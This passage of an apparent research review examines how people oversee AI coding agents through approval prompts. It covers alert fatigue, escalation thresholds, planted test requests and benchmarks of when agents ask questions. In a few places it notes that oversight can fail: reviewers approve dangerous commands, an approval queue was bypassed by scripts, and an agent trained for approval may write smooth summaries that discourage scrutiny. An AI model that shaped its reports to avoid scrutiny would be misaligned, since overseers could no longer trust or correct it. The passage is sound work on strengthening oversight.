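The model's review raised the PPV of the prompts from 39% to 70%, but participants did not catch more of the unauthorised actions. In the simulated chemical plant, a similar increase in PPV made students respond to far more alarms. Yan's estimates for other pairs of groups have a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but probably not one as large as in the chemical plant study.

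However, 18 prompts in about 11 minutes are too few to produce much fatigue, and even the lowest PPV in the study was far higher than in typical coding work. Participants may also have wanted some of the unauthorised actions. In the group that decided on every action, for example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which was unlikely to do harm.

Setting rules in advance didn't help, mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. This group's higher approval rate is hard to explain. People who set a "never" rule did not see those prompts, so more permissive people answered them, but the group also blocked fewer unauthorised actions overall. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the group may have differed from the others.

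### Whether oversight makes people worse at it

The evidence so far fits the idea that people could review requests properly but choose not to. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people also become less able to review them, because overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. A user has to pursue her own goal while checking an agent that produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. As she does less of the work herself, she loses practice and knows less about the state of the project, which makes the next request harder to judge. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same "irony of automation" in industrial control in 1983.

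They also suggest that the effect could reinforce itself. If a company trains its agent to win approval, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills and excessive reliance on automation, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and reports from developers who struggled to stay attentive. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The evidence supports a concern about skills, but much of it comes from tasks other than approving agents' actions, and the paper includes no new experiment. The training loop is still a hypothesis, because no study the paper describes followed people for months as they approved agents' actions to see whether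 they became worse at it.

They propose six kinds of remedy:

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have users record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | Group related actions for review, and let software check what needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track whether reviews get shorter, and plant known errors to see whether users catch them |
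| Training | Have users regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload | Schedule breaks, rotate tasks and divide long shifts |
| Role design | Choose qualified overseers who do not benefit from approving |

Friction is the riskiest of these if a developer applies it to every request. Longer checks leave less time for other work, and busy students in the chemical plant study stopped checking alarms that were unlikely to be real. Mitchell and colleagues would reserve some kinds of friction for high-stakes moments, and acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

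Judging from the alarm experiments, planted errors could help by raising the share of requests that deserve refusal. If one request in 1,000 deserves refusal and an employer adds one planted error for every 50 requests, that share rises from 0.1% to about 2%. That is still low, but the employer can now reward people for catching errors, which gives them a reason to read requests that are almost always harmless. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

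Mitchell and colleagues think better automatic tools would not be enough on their own, because explanations help only people who still have the skill and attention to use them. They also doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for users to assess, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a multi-step plan is already under way.

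### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Even an attentive person can't help with a decision the agent never raises. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that this doesn't show it asked at the right moments. To test that, researchers need tasks for which they know which questions are necessary.

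*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, hides gaps and contradictions in coding tasks so that an agent discovers them only as it works. Its main measure combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, with recall $R$, the share of obstacles the agent asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the positive predictive value (PPV) of the agent's questions, and recall is its hit rate. The benchmark's developers found that some agents were confident in wrong beliefs and didn't notice they were missing information, some detected their uncertainty but made errors anyway, and some asked broad, imprecise questions. Training a mid-sized model to score well on a version of this measure improved its questions and its success on tasks, and the gains carried over to other kinds of work.

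Ask-F1 doesn't account for how much harm a miss does, so an agent can score high and still ask less often than it should. In the worked example, threshold A would score 0.16 and threshold B 0.54, although A is the better choice if a miss does more harm than about 40 false alarms. An agent trained on this measure could learn to ask too rarely when mistakes are very harmful.

*ClarEval* (2026) tested eleven coding agents on ambiguous instructions and found that most lacked systematic skill at clarifying them. It counts the turns an agent needs, which penalises redundant questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that uses evidence from running programs to find questions whose answers would change the code, and asks only those. The method improved question selection in four coding agents. It also gives a practical test for a false alarm, since a question is unnecessary if every plausible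 answer leads to the same program.

These tests measure the agent's detector, not the person's response. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), which evaluates current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, another language model plays the client who answers the questions. A simulated client has no other work and doesn't stop reading after 50 prompts. *CONTRA* leaves the effect on developers' effort to future research.

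### Which laboratory findings carry over

The finding about alerts that applies best to approval requests is that busy people stop paying attention when most alerts are false. The low catch rate in Anthropic's tester study is consistent with this, as is the fact that many users have turned prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

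Easy checks helped less with approval requests than with alarms. When students in the chemical plant study could check alarms, they caught most of the faults the system detected, even when only one alarm in ten was true. Anthropic's testers only had to read a command to check it, but most approved it. One likely reason is that the students lost points for every wrong decision, while the testers were there to write code and apparently lost nothing by approving. An easy check may help only when people have a reason to use it.

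No experiment has shown that people catch more bad requests when fewer requests are unnecessary, although the argument for reducing false alarms implies that they would. It is also unknown whether grading requests by risk would direct attention to the ones that need it, or whether unnecessary requests make people trust an agent less when it doesn't ask.

A study could test the main prediction with developers working on their own projects for several weeks. Researchers would vary the number of requests separately from the share that deserve refusal, because an automatic approver changes both at once. Each of four groups would get either few or many requests, with either a low or a high share of bad ones. As in Anthropic's test, the software would display planted dangerous commands at random times without running them. The researchers would record how many of these each developer caught, how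 many harmless requests she refused and how long she spent on each request.

In the last week, every group would get few requests and a high share of bad ones. People's catch rate should recover quickly if they had decided that reading wasn't worthwhile, but stay low if oversight had worn down their skills, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 25% would take about 200 developers per group if each saw one common test command, so the whole study would need fewer people than Anthropic hired.

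## How sensitive an agent's escalation threshold should be

In the worked example, the sensitive threshold A is better than the strict threshold B if a miss does more harm than about 40 false alarms and the person responds equally well under both. But she gets about six times as many requests under A, most of them needless. If she reads them less carefully as a result, A loses some of the additional hits that justify it.

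### The calculation with a changing response

Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the shares of true escalations that the person handles correctly at thresholds A and B. The agent raises an average of 9.51 of the ten important actions at A and 7.26 at B, so she correctly handles an average of $9.51\,r_A$ and $7.26\,r_B$ of them, respectively. B therefore prevents more harm when $r_A$ is below about 76% of $r_B$.

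False alarms raise that limit. Suppose that a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, and that the person reads the same share of true and false requests. Suppose also that she handles everything she reads correctly, and that a false alarm she doesn't read costs her nothing. With one false alarm as the unit, the total cost per 1,000 actions is

$$\text{A: } 1000 - 852\,r_A \qquad \text{B: } 1000 - 716\,r_B$$

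B is then cheaper whenever $r_A$ is below about 84% of $r_B$. Every value of $r$ in the next table is an assumption.

| Assumed response | $r_A$ | $r_B$ | Handled correctly, A | Handled correctly, B | Total cost, A | Total cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 9.5 | 7.3 | 148 | 284 |
| Slight fall | 80% | 90% | 7.6 | 6.5 | 318 | 356 |
| Steep fall | 60% | 90% | 5.7 | 6.5 | 489 | 356 |
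| Like the chemical-plant students | 16% | 40% | 1.5 | 2.9 | 864 | 714 |
| Like Anthropic's testers | 10.5% | 17% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 910 | 878 |

The chemical-plant row uses the share of alarms that students answered when PPVs were similar and they couldn't check the alarms. The last row assumes that all 1,000 actions fall in one session and that the person catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that.

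Making a miss worse helps A only up to a point. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, A is the better choice only if $r_A$ is at least 94% of $r_B$. At 1,000 false alarms the minimum is 77%, and it never drops below 76%. So if A's additional requests reduce the person's correct responses by more than about a quarter, A is the worse choice however bad a miss would be. High stakes can still favour A if they make the person read more carefully, but a designer would have to show that they do.

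In the last row, the choice of threshold hardly matters. Switching from threshold A to B saves 0.2 important actions, whereas raising the response rate at B from 17% to 50% would save 2.4.

Improving the detector is safer than making the threshold stricter. With the error rates Anthropic published for both stages of auto mode's classifier, a detector would flag 8.3 of the ten important actions (a rough estimate) and raise about four false alarms, so it would catch more important actions than B with fewer false alarms. A would be better only if $r_A$ were at least 97% of the response to that detector's 12 requests.

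### How far to raise the threshold

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out the best threshold for weather warnings when compliance depends on the threshold. In the standard calculation, if protection costs 1% of the loss it prevents, forecasters should warn whenever the probability of the event exceeds 1%. Roulston and Smith assumed instead that people comply with a share $q$ of warnings:

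$$q = p_w^{\lambda}$$

Here $p_w$ is the lowest probability at which forecasters issue a warning, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly people react to false alarms. If $\lambda$ is zero, everyone always complies.

With a moderate cry-wolf effect ($\lambda$ around 0.2) and fairly common confident forecasts, the best threshold rose from 1% to about 30%, and the expected cost fell by more than half. The formula predicts compliance of about 40% at the lower threshold and 79% at the higher one.

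The gain was below 5% when people were very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were rare. Such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the forecasts aren't good enough.

If the same curve applied to the agent, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold would rise from a probability of about 1% to about 15%. The agent would flag 68% of the important actions instead of 93%, but send 14 requests per 1,000 actions instead of 81. The total loss would fall by about a fifth. These results depend on the curve, which nobody has measured for people who supervise agents. Roulston and Smith call the relationship poorly understood even for weather warnings.

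### Too few true requests or too many requests

A sensitive threshold can reduce $r$ in two ways. It lowers the PPV, so the person has less reason to believe that any given request matters. It also produces more requests, which can use up her attention even if every request is justified.

These problems can occur separately. An agent that takes 50 actions a day at threshold A asks its user about five times a day. She has time to read every request, but ten in eleven are needless. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day at threshold B gets about 1,700 requests a day. Two in five matter, but reading them all at a minute each would take 29 hours. More reviewers would help the company, but they would not help a user who has stopped believing her agent.

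Evidence from medicine suggests that both the number of alerts and the share that are uninformative matter. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts for vaccines or cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not judge every reminder by hand.

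Ancker and colleagues found no effect of the number of patients or visits on clinicians' responses. Responses to six new reminders also did not decline over the months after their introduction, although a decline would be expected if clinicians simply got used to them. Ancker and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts or reduce the work if clinicians are overloaded, but change an alert's appearance or retire it if they have grown used to it.

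The study is observational, and accepting a reminder is not the same as handling it correctly. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple effect of alert volume. Still, hospital staff describe a similar mixture of causes. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, lists clinical relevance separately from time pressure and information overload. It also reports that staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason, so a justified request can fail because of its timing.

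The closest test for AI agents is Yan's experiment. Participants caught no more of the unauthorised actions when a model's review left them with fewer prompts, a larger share of which were justified. Neither remedy is certain to raise $r$, so a designer has to measure it.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated how the number of escalated actions affects a reviewer overseeing coding agents. Turan collected 125 actions, most deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulated agent escalated every action that scored above a threshold.

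Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless request, 5 to running an action that needed approval and 50 to running one that the agent should never have run. If the reviewer made no mistakes, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty, because the scores did not separate dangerous actions from safe ones well enough.

Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. After $\ell$ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

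$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first $C$ reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. "Danger let through" in the results is the share of the 83 dangerous actions that went ahead, either because the agent did not ask or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Capacity $C$, in reviews | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the agent escalates everything |
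|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. But no people took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data, and a reviewer who gets worse with every request will almost inevitably do better with fewer. The labels are also one author's judgement. Turan acknowledges all this and presents the result as a reason to run a human study.

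The 64% and 72% figures don't show how often a real agent should ask, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, compared with perhaps one in a hundred in ordinary work. The simulation also can't show whether false alarms make reviewers disbelieve requests, because so many of its requests are justified and its reviewer tires equally fast whether they are or not.

In this model, over-escalation does harm only because of the order of the queue. A dangerous action that the agent doesn't escalate always goes ahead, while even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five, so adding a request to the end of the queue can only help. Extra requests do harm when they come earlier and delay dangerous actions until the reviewer is tired. If she saw the riskiest actions first, escalating everything would be the safest policy in the model, though it would still burden her. This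 supports grading requests by risk as much as it supports a stricter threshold, at least for requests that can wait, since an agent that stops for each answer can't sort its requests in advance.

### Research on when a model should defer to an expert

Turan takes the idea of a reviewer who tires from research on learning to defer, in which a model learns which cases to hand to a human expert. Most of this work assumes that the expert is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their method, FALCON, assigns each case based on the case itself and how many cases the expert has already judged. Designers can also set limits on the share of cases that goes to the expert.

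Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images with simulated experts, who improve briefly as they warm up and then decline. Averaged over all levels of deferral, FALCON was roughly one to three percentage points more accurate than the best of four earlier methods. It again did best when the simulated experts followed a decline taken from real radiologists, whose recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

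That decline is fairly gentle and would not overturn the case for threshold A. If the person's response fell at the same steady rate, she would handle about 77% of true requests correctly with B's 17 requests and 72% with A's 108. A would still be better if a miss did more harm than about 50 false alarms, up from 40. Tiredness alone may therefore matter less than disbelief, although what holds for radiologists, who read images for a living, may not hold for a developer clicking through prompts.

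Zhang and colleagues also report a result that favours asking more often. When the simulated expert's accuracy stayed above 80% throughout, dividing the cases between the model and the expert was no better than using just one of them. The expert was more accurate than the model, so the only reason to send her fewer cases was to save her time.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, treat attention as a fixed quantity instead. Their system, DeCCaF, assigns fraud alerts to a model and nine simulated analysts, each with a limit on cases per batch. It estimates who is likely to judge each case correctly, weights false alarms and missed fraud by their costs, and chooses the assignment with the lowest expected cost within those limits. This reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4%. The analysts' accuracy does not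 change with their workload, so the method applies to teams that stop when their time runs out rather than continuing less carefully.

### A procedure for setting the threshold

No study has tested a complete procedure for setting an agent's escalation threshold, but each step has some evidence behind it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) covers several of the steps, drawing on published research and on systems that Jarmak runs, and notes where the evidence is weak.

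#### Forbid what no click should permit

A designer should first remove from the agent's reach any action that nobody should be able to approve by reflex, because doing so changes all the later estimates. Even threshold A misses one important action in 20, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Asking for approval is therefore not enough protection against an action that would be disastrous if taken once by mistake, such as deleting a company's database along with its backups. The agent should be unable to take such an action, and a person who needs it done can do it herself.

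The prohibition must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Turan distinguishes between an agent configured to ask for permission and one that cannot act without it, such as an agent with no real access to the network or to deployment. Turan argues that only the second kind rules out a bypass. Jarmak describes an approval queue that seemed strict until an audit found scripts that ran without approval whenever a required component was missing.

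Some other actions are legitimate but should always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record. Jarmak's policy requires confirmation every time an agent deletes a directory or branch or overwrites shared history, but not when it restarts a service.

#### Estimate the base rate and the detector's errors

The base rate has to come from a random sample of everything the agent does, including the actions it takes without asking. If reviewers find ten important actions in a sample of 1,000, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At threshold A, the PPV would then be between 5% and 15%.

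Reviewers will also disagree. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, so the estimated share of actions that need attention was about twice as high with the cautious reviewer's labels. Language models are a poor substitute for people here, but a designer who relies on one person's labels may be measuring that person's attitude to risk. The labels should come from the people who would bear the consequences, and more than one of them should judge each doubtful case.

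Reviewing the agent's requests shows how many false alarms it raises, but finding its misses requires checking actions it didn't flag. Jarmak recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged actions, taking more samples where the detector is likely to fail and correcting for the uneven sampling. At threshold A, one unflagged action in 1,800 is a miss, so random checks would have to cover about 18,000 actions to find ten. In the worked example, about two-thirds of the misses lie within half a standard deviation below the threshold, a band that contains 13% of the unflagged actions, so sampling it heavily saves a lot of work. Some random checks are still necessary because a detector that is wrong about what the user authorised may give a dangerous action a very low score.

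The designer can then convert the rates into a number of requests because, as Jarmak points out, people can't judge from a percentage alone whether those available can handle them.

#### Measure the response with planted requests

The approval log can't show $r$. Jarmak mentions a practitioner's suggestion of giving an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure.

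Planted test requests, like those in Anthropic's tester study, measure $r$ directly, but nobody seems to have studied them as a routine tool for supervising agents. The closest support is Alves and colleagues' suggestion that a deferral system should periodically send each expert some randomly selected cases, to evaluate the experts fairly and notice when their behaviour changes.

The designer has to measure $r$ at more than one threshold, since a single value doesn't show how it changes. Distinguishing a response rate of 60% from one of 71% would take around 270 planted requests at each threshold. A difference of about that size decides between A and B when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The planted requests must also be rare, or they will raise the response rate they are supposed to measure. If one request in 100 is planted, the designer needs about 27,000 requests per threshold,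 which a large company can collect across its users but a small team can't.

A small team could instead record how often people approve a request without opening the attached evidence, which Jarmak suggests measuring anyway. For requests that nobody can judge without the evidence, this gives only an upper limit on $r$, because people can open a file without understanding it.

#### Set a threshold for each kind of action

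Under the earlier rule, an agent should ask when the probability that an action needs a person exceeds $C_{FA}/(C_{FA}+C_M)$. If a needless request takes one minute and an unwanted edit takes five minutes to undo, the agent should ask when that probability is above about 17%. If a mistake would destroy eight hours of work, it should ask above 0.2%. A single threshold would make the agent ask far too often about edits or far too rarely about destructive actions.

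Each request may also do more harm than taking up a minute of someone's time. In the table's "steep fall" row, A's 91 additional requests reduce the response rate from 90% to 60%, or by a third of a percentage point each. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, each additional request does further harm equal to 2.4 false alarms by reducing attention to the 7.3 true requests that B would have sent anyway. Under these assumptions, a designer should count each needless request as more than three false alarms. The requests to cut are those about actions that are easy to undo, because they leave less attention for requests about dangerous actions.

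Suppose that 100 of the agent's 1,000 actions are hard to undo, including half of the ten important ones, and that the agent uses threshold A for these 100 and threshold B for the rest. It sends about 27 requests, a quarter of what it would send using A alone, and 31% of them are for important actions. It flags 95% of the important actions that are hard to undo and 73% of the other important ones. The split is invented, and the example assumes that the detector works equally well on both groups, but any similar split gives most of A's protection for the actions that need it most.

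Besides consequence and reversibility, Jarmak would consider how novel a case is, whether monitors disagree about it, how good the evidence is and whether a qualified person is available. Jarmak also keeps a separate record for each kind of action, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that the agent can safely replace a company's passwords.

#### Attach evidence that takes seconds to check

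Students in the simulated chemical plant rarely ignored improbable alarms when they had the means and time to check them. An agent's request can similarly let a person check it by showing what the action would do instead of just the command. Jarmak suggests attaching something a reviewer could use to prove the agent wrong, such as a test, the result of a sandbox trial or the rule the action might break. Each request should also state the outcome at stake, the options and why the agent can't decide, and ask a question the person can answer in one line.

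Jarmak uses a version of this format but has not measured whether it saves attention or catches more mistakes. The general principle has better evidence. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with a task, instead of just accepting an AI system's answer, when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. In another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, design features that forced people to think reduced overreliance where explanations had failed. For consequential decisions, Jarmak therefore has the reviewer make a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, so it only makes sense for a small share of requests.

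The request can also show how probable the danger is, as a likelihood alarm does. Roulston and Smith favour giving probabilities because a forecaster who issues a plain warning has to guess how serious an error would be for the recipient and how many false alarms the recipient will tolerate. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites studies in which people made better decisions with probabilities than with a single best guess, but still not the best possible ones.

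### When asking more often remains right

People who favour a sensitive threshold are right about agents that make few requests in total. If an agent takes 50 actions a day, choosing A over B adds between four and five requests a day. A person who can judge each one in a few seconds has little reason to stop reading them, and the additional hits take her almost no effort. Similarly, a crew that gets a TCAS advisory once every several years can treat each one as real.

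The same is true when reviewers keep reading. A reviewer who has no other task and can see the effects of each request at a glance may respond almost as well at A as at B. As long as planted requests show that $r_A$ is above the break-even, the designer should keep the sensitive threshold and not cut requests just because users complain about them. If $r$ is low at both thresholds, the designer should first fix the evidence or the workload, because a stricter threshold would lose hits and might not make anyone read the requests.

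Asking more often also makes sense for clarifying questions, which the person can't answer by reflex. Answering one takes her a few seconds and may save hours of work on the wrong thing.

Finally, an agent should ask more often when it is new or has started a new kind of work, because nobody yet knows the base rate of harmful actions. Every request a person reads carefully helps to estimate it. After 300 actions with none harmful, the true rate could still be about 1%, the same as in the worked example. Jarmak notes that for rare, serious failures, a team may never collect enough observations to justify removing the request, even if every outcome so far has been good.
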